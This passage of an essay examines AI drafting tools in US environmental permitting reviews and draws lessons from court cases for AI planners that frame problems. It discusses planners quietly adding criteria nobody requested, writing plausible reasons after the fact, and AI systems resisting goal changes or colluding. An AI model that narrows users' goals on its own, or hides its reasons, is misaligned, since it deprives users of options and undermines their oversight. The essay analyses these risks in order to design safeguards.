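SearchNEPA, which came out in late 2024, has more than 600 users, including staff at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Interior Department. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reports in its slides, *PermitAI*, that the tool makes research for reviews around 50% more efficient.

WriteNEPA is the tool most likely to affect a purpose statement directly. It generates a template and fills it in from preselected sources, and an expert then verifies the draft. This should work well for facts such as a wetland's acreage. The obvious source for a purpose statement is the applicant's description of its project, and a draft that follows that description closely would pass a check against it. In Marion's case, such a check would have confirmed that the city wanted one lake but would not have tested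 whether one lake was necessary.

CommentNEPA could help or harm critics of a narrow purpose. The laboratory tested it on more than ten real sets of comments from four agencies. The tool sorted comments much as experts did and cut the time needed by 94% on average, processing more than 2,500 comments an hour. At that rate, it would have needed about 38 hours for the 94,534 comments on CEQ's 2022 rule. It also picks out the original text that people add to form letters, which a tired reader might miss. But officials who read only the summaries depend on its categories. If it files a proposal for a cheaper pipeline under "water supply" instead of "alternatives", the person writing the alternatives section may never see it.

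### A library of old purpose statements

The tools draw on NEPATEC, a collection of past reviews that Munikoti, Nally and colleagues organized with standard labels in *NEPATEC v2.0*. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2025) released this version to the public in August 2025. By the laboratory's count, it holds 140,000 documents from 60,000 projects. About a fifth of those who have downloaded it are consultants and other companies, so it may also influence drafts that agencies receive from outside.

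Most of these documents contain no comparison of alternatives. *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), by the environmental group Clean Air Task Force and the data scientist Kasey Zapatka, covered 31,508 energy-related reviews in the collection. In 91% of them, the agency had classed the action as normally harmless and so wrote neither an EIS nor an assessment. The remaining reviews were roughly 2,800 assessments and EISs. The analysts also found that data remained limited for some agencies that matter in energy reviews.

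A drafter who searches for a model purpose statement will find what agencies published, good or bad. PermitLex could help, because it covers 857 federal decisions and links them to the underlying reviews where SearchNEPA has them. The drafter could use those links to identify statements that courts rejected, but not narrow ones that nobody challenged.

### What agencies have announced

On April 15, 2025, President Trump told agencies to make "maximum use" of technology in environmental reviews. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) responded on May 30 with its *Permitting Technology Action Plan* (2025), which set out ten capabilities that agencies' systems should have. Most concern data, maps and case tracking. CEQ wanted AI to help sort and answer public comments, and it expected well-organized data to let AI analyse old studies and support drafting later on. The plan did not discuss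 purpose statements.

One of the ten capabilities is "access to screening criteria", by which CEQ meant the rules an agency uses to decide things like whether a project can skip an EIS. CEQ asked agencies to publish these rules so that companies can design less harmful projects. The capability doesn't cover the criteria that a purpose statement imposes on alternatives. An agency could carry out the plan in full and still leave readers to infer those criteria from the statement's wording, as at Mill Road.

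The Interior Department, whose Bureau of Land Management lost the Eagle Mountain case, issued an order called "Leading Interior's Path to Artificial Intelligence Transformation" on September 17, 2025, according to the department's *Secretary’s Orders*. The order says AI has already streamlined environmental reviews, and it requires a "human-in-the-loop", according to *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. That phrase doesn't specify when the human must be involved. A person might settle the purpose before the AI starts work, or might first see it in a finished draft with the alternatives already chosen.

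The law firm advised companies to make sure that agencies document and can explain their use of AI, because opponents may challenge it in court. This is especially good advice for purpose statements, because a criterion carried over unnoticed from a model's draft may have no recorded reason.

The Army Corps of Engineers plans to spend $7.1 million on an AI system that connects the separate steps of its environmental reviews and automates routine tasks, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting*. The system is mainly for managing work, and it doesn't change the district engineer's duty to exercise independent judgment.

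### Tests of reading and drafting

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory first tested whether language models, the AI systems behind these tools, could answer questions about environmental impact statements. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024) used questions ranging from simple facts to complex problems. Every model did best when the researchers gave it the passage containing the answer, and did worse when it had to work from long documents. The models tested are now old.

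The laboratory and OpenAI then built a drafting test. *DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, has 102 tasks based on published EISs. Nineteen experts wrote the instructions and marking schemes. Each task included a project description, a list of source documents, detailed instructions and criteria for success. For a section about the land around Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, the expert asked for five paragraphs and specified what the second should describe.

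The researchers compared three coding agents, which can plan their work, open files and search the web, with a simpler setup that used the same underlying models. In that setup, a search program picked out relevant passages and the model wrote from them. Each system wrote five drafts per task. Three language models graded every draft five times, from 1 (seriously flawed) to 5 (fully correct and complete).

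| System | Accuracy | Clarity | References | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (agent) | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.75 |
| Codex CLI (agent) | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.23 | 3.52 | 3.27 |
| Gemini CLI (agent) | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.37 | 3.38 | 2.90 |
| GPT-5 (passages only) | 1.90 | 4.11 | 3.04 | 1.63 | 2.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (passages only) | 1.72 | 4.02 | 2.71 | 1.46 | 2.22 |
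| Gemini 2.5 Pro (passages only) | 1.68 | 4.10 | 2.61 | 1.63 | 2.21 |

The agents were clearly better overall than the models without agents, but the two groups differed little in clarity. GPT-5 without an agent scored 4.11 for clarity and 1.90 for accuracy, so an official could not have told from the prose that its draft was poor.

Experts also graded drafts for 25 of the tasks. They gave Claude Code 4.10, Gemini CLI 3.43 and Codex CLI 3.19, whereas the language models that judged the drafts had ranked Codex CLI above Gemini CLI. The experts saw only the draft that the language models rated best out of each agent's five, so a single draft would probably be slightly worse. They thought some of Claude Code's drafts matched or beat the published text, but that some of Codex CLI's needed more work than writing the section without AI.

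The agents averaged about 8 to 14 minutes per draft. The laboratory estimates they could save an expert one to five hours on a subsection, or up to about 15% of the time it takes to draft an EIS section. All these systems date from 2025, and their makers had released more capable models by the time the paper came out, so the scores probably understate the performance agencies could get now.

### Why the drafting scores say little about purpose

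Only three of the 102 tasks were purpose-and-need sections, and one was an alternatives section. Each system wrote fifteen purpose statements, five per task, but Acharya and colleagues did not report separate scores for them. They included few such sections because these "rely heavily on agency and applicant input". That is a sensible reason for a test of drafting, but it means they treated the purpose as something people would mostly supply.

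The agents did at least as well on the tasks that experts considered hardest for a human writer, a group meant to include purpose statements, as they did on easier ones. The researchers suggested that harder tasks may come with more structure and clearer constraints, which help an agent. If so, the result may reflect the instructions more than the agents' judgment. An agency cannot give such clear instructions before it has decided what its project is for.

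The grading also favors the agency's original choice. Graders compared each draft with the published section, using criteria the expert had written for that task. If the Marion reservoir had been one of the tasks, a draft that repeated the need for a single lake could have scored well, while one that described the need as water for the city and the district might have lost marks for omitting a required detail. The researchers acknowledged that their criteria "do not fully reflect legal defensibility", a limitation that matters especially for the wording of the purpose.

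### Asking, assuming and accepting

How a model frames an open request is a separate question from how well it drafts. When someone asks for help with a problem, a model can ask what the person wants or guess. It can treat a solution the person mentions as a requirement or as one idea among several, and it can offer options that differ in kind or only in detail. The person can then rewrite the model's framing or approve it unchanged. DraftNEPABench doesn't test any of this directly because of its design.

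The agents ran without human feedback, so an agent unsure about the purpose had nobody to ask. We could not infer from a low rate of questions in that setting how the same agent would behave with an official there to answer.

Every task description also named the proposed project. Testing whether a model fixes on a solution would require comparing requests that name one with requests that describe only the problem. In the alternatives task, a grader who compares an AI agent's list with the agency's published one can see what the agent left out, but may give no credit for a good option the agency missed. The researchers also averaged the scores of the five drafts of each task, and these averages don't show how much an agent's ideas vary from one attempt to the next.

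The experts' reviews come closest to showing how people respond to an AI's framing, but they don't test this directly. The experts graded text and did not have to approve a project or choose between two ways of stating its purpose. Most had also written the instructions themselves, so they knew what belonged in the section before they saw the draft. An official who begins with the draft has no such standard and may be less likely to notice a missing option.

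This would not be hard to test directly. Researchers could give a model the traffic counts and maps for Mill Road and request a purpose statement, mentioning only the morning queues in one version of the request and adding in the other that the county is thinking of a four-lane bridge. They could then count how many of the county's five criteria appear in each statement and how many of the twelve options it would allow. If 40% of the statements named Mill Road after the first request and 60% after the second, about 100 drafts of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would also have to cover many different projects, because drafts about one bridge show only how the model handles that project.

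The part of the study involving officials would take longer. One group could edit the model's statement while another wrote its own from the same facts, and the researchers could compare which options each statement left open. If the first group mostly corrected grammar and kept the four lanes, its approval would be weak evidence that anyone had considered whether the bridge needed four.

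## What the case law implies for an AI planner that writes its own problem statement

An official who edits an AI-drafted purpose statement works under an agency's rules, but someone who asks an AI planner for options usually has no such rules to follow. The planner turns the request into a problem statement, which sets out the goal, limits and success criteria. It then looks for options, drops the ones that don't meet the criteria or limits, and recommends one of the rest. The rulings on purpose statements don't bind AI planners, so any lesson from them is by analogy. But the judges faced much the same problem, because the people who proposed a project had often shaped the criteria that the alternatives had to meet.

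### Who does each job

In a NEPA permit case, several parties share the work that an AI planner can do alone.

| Job | NEPA permit case | AI planner |
|---|---|---|
| Has the problem | Applicant | User |
| Proposes a project | Applicant | Planner |
| Drafts the purpose or problem statement | Applicant, its consultant or the agency | Planner |
| Lists and screens the options | Consultant or agency | Planner |
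| Objects | Other agencies and the public | Nobody, unless someone arranges it |
| Approves | Agency official | User or a colleague |
| Reviews the approval | Judge | Nobody, unless someone arranges it |

The planner therefore resembles the applicant and its consultant together. It does more than write down what the user said, because drafting involves choices. In the Toledo case, the D.C. Circuit held that Coffman's drafts and its responses to comments made the firm "more than the agency's amanuensis", meaning more than someone who takes dictation. An AI planner also makes choices when it turns "cut our energy costs" into four criteria.

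The human approver resembles the agency official who signs the permit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Approver is the fourth, so the agent already has a great deal of autonomy at that level. But a user could take different roles at different stages, for example by collaborating on the problem statement and only approving the plan.

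The Corps had to ask Marion why the city wanted a single lake, and Marion had an interest in the answer. By contrast, the person approving an AI planner's work is often the person with the problem, and can say at once whether a criterion matters, but only if the planner shows its criteria.

### What a choice of three options guarantees

Suppose a planner offers two plans and the option of doing nothing. If it describes all three accurately, the approver can avoid any plan that is worse than doing nothing. That protection is useful, but the options the planner left out could still have been better by any amount. Each criterion the planner adds can remove options but not add them, so the best remaining option can't improve and may get worse.

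Listing more alternatives may not help if they are all variations on one idea. The Corps studied five alternatives for Denver's water, and all five enlarged the same reservoir. An AI planner could produce fifty such variations in a few minutes, and an approver who worked through them all might feel more confident than someone who had seen two, without having any more reason to be.

### Ten ways to cut a hospital's energy bill

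In this invented example, a hospital spends $5 million a year on energy. Its director asks an AI planner to cut that cost by at least $400,000 a year, using measures that pay for themselves within five years and don't close any wards. The planner writes: "Reduce the hospital's energy use, saving at least $400,000 a year, with a payback of five years or less and no ward closures." It finds ten options and tests them against the four criteria in that sentence.

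| Option (invented) | Saves $400,000 or more a year | Pays back within five years | Closes no ward | Uses less energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New boilers | yes ($500,000) | yes (4 years) | yes | yes |
| New chillers | yes ($450,000) | yes (4 years) | yes | yes |
| LED lighting | no ($250,000) | yes (3 years) | yes | yes |
| Retuned heating controls | no ($200,000) | yes (6 months) | yes | yes |
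| Heat pumps | yes ($600,000) | no (8 years) | yes | yes |
| Insulation inside the walls | yes ($450,000) | no (15 years) | no | yes |
| Cheaper supply contract | yes ($480,000) | yes (about 2 weeks) | yes | no |
| Battery charged at night | yes ($420,000) | yes (4 years) | yes | no |
| Solar panels over the car park | yes ($440,000) | no (7 years) | yes | no |
| Running the laundry at night | no ($100,000) | yes (6 months) | yes | no |

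Only the boilers and the chillers pass. The director sees those two and the option of doing nothing.

| Criterion | Options that fail it | Options removed by this criterion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Saves $400,000 or more a year | 3 | 2 |
| Pays back within five years | 3 | 1 |
| Closes no ward | 1 | 0 |
| Uses less energy | 4 | 2 |

Three of the criteria came from the director. The planner added the fourth when it changed "cost" to "use". The hospital could lower its bill by using less energy or by paying less for the energy it uses. If the planner drops the fourth criterion, the supply contract and the battery return to the list, which grows from two options to four.

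The contract would cost $20,000 in fees and save $480,000 a year. The boilers would cost $2 million and save $500,000 a year. If the hospital could do only one of these, choosing the boilers would mean spending an extra $1.98 million to save an extra $20,000 a year, which would take 99 years to recover. The director might still want the boilers because the old ones are failing or because the hospital wants to burn less gas, and the hospital might also do both. But the director can't compare these options without knowing that the contract exists.

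The planner also tested each measure alone, which its statement doesn't require. Together, better lighting and retuned controls would cost $850,000 and save about $450,000 a year, so they would pay for themselves in under two years. As a pair they meet all four criteria, including the one the director never asked for. The highway agency in Utah made the same mistake when it rejected partial solutions without considering them together.

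The example understates the risk in one respect, because its table shows the options the planner rejected. A planner that writes "reduce energy use" before it searches may never think of a supply contract, so the contract would not be listed and nobody could question its exclusion. It would be safer for the planner to collect options using the director's own words before writing the criteria.

### Which role should own the problem statement

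Eric Drexler proposed organizing AI systems into "open agencies", in which different systems plan, evaluate and act, in contrast to a single agent that does everything in pursuit of its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he had already objected to modeling advanced AI as one rational mind.

An open agency works in stages:

1. Several generative models receive a goal as a prompt and produce varied plans.
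2. Other systems compare and criticize the plans.
3. People choose a plan with the help of that advice.
4. Separate agents carry out the plan in small steps, with set budgets and schedules.
5. Monitors check the results, which people can use to revise the plan.

One way Drexler wanted to make AI safer was to avoid agents that defend their goals against change. A model that receives its goal as a prompt has less reason to defend it. Putting the goal in a prompt also helps with framing, because people outside the planner can read it.

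But Drexler's proposal does not settle who turns a loose request into that text. He also allows the prompt to contain "sketches or precedents that suggest the general nature of a desired plan". If the hospital's prompt included a sketch of a new boiler room, ten competing planners might all return boiler rooms, because competition does little to widen a prompt they share.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) addresses the problem more directly with "intent compilation", which means turning a partly specified human purpose into documents or other artifacts that people can inspect and that bind what the system does. A problem statement could be one of these artifacts. Making it binding would keep the system from drifting away from the user's goal, but would also carry an early mistake into every later step. Inspection helps only if the reader notices the mistake, and the mistake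 in "reduce energy use" is easy to miss because the phrase sounds so much like what the director said.

The planner is a poor choice to own the criteria because it can fit them to a plan it already has. A system that evaluates plans would be applying its own criteria and might miss their flaws. The system that carries out the plan might favor work it can do itself. For example, a system that can order equipment but can't negotiate could leave out the supply contract. CEQ's former rules dealt with a similar bias in agencies. As *NEPA and Transportation Decisionmaking* explains, they required an agency to include reasonable alternatives outside its jurisdiction.

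That leaves the user, whose goals these are. In the Toledo case, Judge Thomas wrote that Congress did not expect agencies to decide what applicants' goals should be. He was defending an applicant's freedom to choose a narrow goal, but by the same principle, a planner should not change the director's goal. The planner could still suggest changes to the statement, but they would take effect only if the director accepted them. This division of work is an inference from the cases and goes beyond Drexler's proposal.

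The director could own the statement without spending long on it, by reading four short criteria and striking out any that nobody asked for. This should happen before the planner shows any plans, because someone who has just seen a good design for a boiler room may read the criteria with boilers in mind. Downs, in *How might AI agents create space for planning before action?*, draws on research with carers, teachers and charity workers to propose separate spaces for contemplation, planning and action. Contemplation would be a natural time to settle the statement.

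The user would also have to retain ownership of the problem statement after work began. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler wants feedback to revise "both means and ends". If the planner could make those revisions alone, it could start with a good problem statement and narrow it a month later.

### Safeguards in the wording

In the Thunder Basin decision, the Tenth Circuit rejected a "need" for more lethal control of prairie dogs, which suggests that a problem statement should describe ends and leave the means open. The Forest Service's 2009 plan shows how to keep a method available without requiring it. In the most protected prairie dog habitat, staff could use poison only near the boundary, and only after suitable non-lethal methods had failed. The hospital's planner could similarly treat lower energy use as one way to reach the savings target.

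A broader statement admits more options that someone has to study, and it can be too broad. The director wants lower energy bills to help the hospital's finances, but a planner that wrote "improve the hospital's finances" would have to consider closing the cafeteria. Sometimes the user wants a particular method. Thomas cited a case in which Congress had told the Department of Transportation to write safety rules for carrying nuclear fuel by interstate highway, so the department did not have to study sending the fuel around New York City by barge. A director who asks for a comparison of boilers should get one, perhaps with a sentence mentioning the supply contract.

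A planner can follow this rule and still predetermine the result by setting a numerical target that only new boilers meet, so someone would have to check which options the target excludes.

The Marion reservoir decision also implies that a planner should justify joining two needs. The Seventh Circuit said it "defies common sense" to conclude that a common problem necessarily demands a common solution. If the hospital also needs more reliable backup power, a planner that looks for one project to meet both needs might keep the battery and reject every pair of cheaper measures. Unless the planner can show that the needs depend on each other, as Denver's partly did, it should accept any combination of measures that meets both.

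The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten ways to save money and six ways to provide backup power make sixty pairs, assuming no measure does both. An AI planner could estimate the cost of all sixty, but few directors would read about them all, so it would have to choose which to show, and could narrow the list again in doing so. It might also justify the joint project by making a plausible claim about shared installation costs. It should support that claim with a figure, which the Corps never did for Marion.

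### Safeguards in the screening

The Ninth Circuit's Willow ruling suggests that an AI planner should test its preferred plan against every criterion it used to reject other plans and show the results side by side, which takes only one more row in a table.

At Thunder Basin, such a row for the preferred 2020 plan would have shown that the Forest Service needed to explain how the plan fit with a conclusion it had reached in 2013. One purpose of the plan was to keep conditions that would not rule out reintroducing the black-footed ferret. In 2013 the agency had concluded that fully granting Wyoming's request for more poisoning and shooting would "preclude any future black-footed ferret reintroductions". The 2020 plan expanded both methods, though not exactly as Wyoming had asked, so the two positions may be compatible. The check would not have helped the hospital's director, because the boilers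 pass all four tests.

The planner should also explain each exclusion. In the Wyoming drilling case, Judge Chutkan could check the BLM's reason for rejecting slower drilling only because the agency had stated one. CEQ's former rules required agencies to discuss briefly why they had eliminated alternatives. For the hospital, one line would be enough, and a director who read it would probably put the contract back: "Supply contract: saves $480,000 a year, rejected because it does not reduce energy use, a criterion added by the planner."

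The planner should record these reasons when it rejects the options. Chutkan refused to consider a better argument that the BLM's lawyers made later, and we should be even more cautious with a language model, which can write a convincing reason for almost any decision after making it. The drawback is mostly the time it takes to read the record. Ten lines are manageable, but a planner that generates thousands of plans would have to group them, and a careless grouping could hide a good plan. The record also wouldn't cover options the planner never thought of. Drexler expects generative models to produce many plans and discard most of them, so keeping the discarded plans would at least show how widely the models had searched.

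An AI planner should always keep the do-nothing option on its list. The D.C. Circuit called that option "required" even as it let the FAA compare Toledo's plan with no other alternative. Including it takes little work, but it is easy to describe unfairly. The hospital's planner could overstate the cost of doing nothing, as Judge Buckley thought the FAA had in Toledo, by counting $500,000 a year in lost savings indefinitely. If the hospital will have to replace its old boilers in three years anyway, it would lose those savings only until then.

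### A second author or tester

The Toledo ruling on Coffman also supports having someone other than the planner write or test the problem statement. A user who accepts a critic that the planner has selected and briefed has not obtained an independent review, just as the FAA had not when it merely agreed to the Port Authority's choice of Coffman.

One method would be to give a second model the director's original request and ask it to write its own statement without seeing the planner's. The user could then compare the options each statement allows. If the second model wrote "reduce the hospital's energy bill", the two lists of options would differ by the contract and the battery. The director could settle this by saying whether the hospital wants to use less energy or only to pay less for it. This comparison is also an inference from the case, although it fits easily into Drexler's scheme.

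Separating the roles would cost little money. In *Role Architectures*, Drexler points out that one model can play several roles with different prompts, and that cross-checks take computing time "rather than salaries". Separation also has drawbacks. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) compares bounded AI services inside human control loops with agents that control more of the process themselves, and describes a trade-off of transparency and steerability against autonomy and robustness. If the price of boilers doubled overnight, a planner that had to wait for the director to approve a new statement would respond more slowly.

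The larger problem is that a second model may make the same mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the planner wrongly changes "cost" to "use" in 30 requests out of 100. If the second model makes this mistake independently and at the same rate, both will make it in about 9 requests, and comparing their outputs will catch the planner's other 21 or so mistakes. If the second model repeats the mistake in 24 of the planner's 30 cases, the comparison will catch only 6.

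Drexler argues that deliberately making AI systems different can almost guarantee that attempts at collusion among them will fail. But two models can make the same mistake without colluding. Both may have learned from similar text that saving energy means using less of it. One model playing two roles seems especially likely to repeat its own mistake, so the version of this safeguard that is easiest to set up may also be the weakest. Someone from the hospital's finance office might notice the missing contract sooner than a third model would.

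### What NEPA provides and an AI planner lacks

Outsiders supplied much of the evidence against narrow purposes. Landowners named the pipeline that could serve Marion, and Fort Wayne's airport authority wrote the letter that undermined Burlington's case for Toledo. These outsiders had their own reasons to look for alternatives, and they could read a public document and sue the agency. By contrast, a hospital's energy buyer may know supply contracts well but never see the AI planner's problem statement.

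An organization could do some of this itself. It could show the statement to the people a plan would affect and give them a few days to suggest options. It could save the original request, every version of the statement and the reasons for each exclusion. It could also let someone with no part in the plan send the statement back for revision. This would take staff time and might expose confidential information, so it makes sense for a hospital's energy system but not for booking a flight. The reviewer might still defer to the director as readily as most judges defer to agencies.

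An applicant's bias is fairly easy to predict. Marion wanted its lake, so an official knew where to be skeptical. An AI planner may narrow a problem without having any stake in the result, perhaps because one phrase often follows another in the text it learned from, or because some options are easier to describe. A disclosure form like the one Coffman failed to sign would not reveal this kind of narrowing. But a narrow statement excludes the same options whatever the cause, and the Seventh Circuit did not require a bad motive. It presumed the Corps's failure at Marion was inadvertent and still ordered the permit canceled.

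Some planners may acquire a bias from the people who make or choose them, for example if a boiler company supplies the planner. Drexler notes in *Role Architectures* that people tend to spread the kinds of AI systems whose results appeal to them, which creates pressure toward such systems even if nobody plans it. If users like short lists and quick decisions, planners that offer few options may become more common. Marion's statement affected one creek, but a planner that a thousand hospitals use could leave supply contracts out of a thousand comparisons.

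An AI planner can change its problem statement and search again in minutes, while an agency may need years to write a new EIS. If the statement has four criteria, repeating the search without each one and then without each pair takes ten extra searches. With twelve criteria it takes 78, which is still practical if the planner reports only the options that beat its preferred plan on something the user asked for. In the hospital example, the search without "uses less energy" would find a contract that pays for itself in about two weeks.

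Each of these searches has to start from the revised statement, because retesting the old list can't find options that were never on it. The searches also need to happen before the approval. Once the hospital has paid for its boilers, the contract will have to compete with equipment already installed, much as any alternative for Denver would now have to compete with a finished dam.
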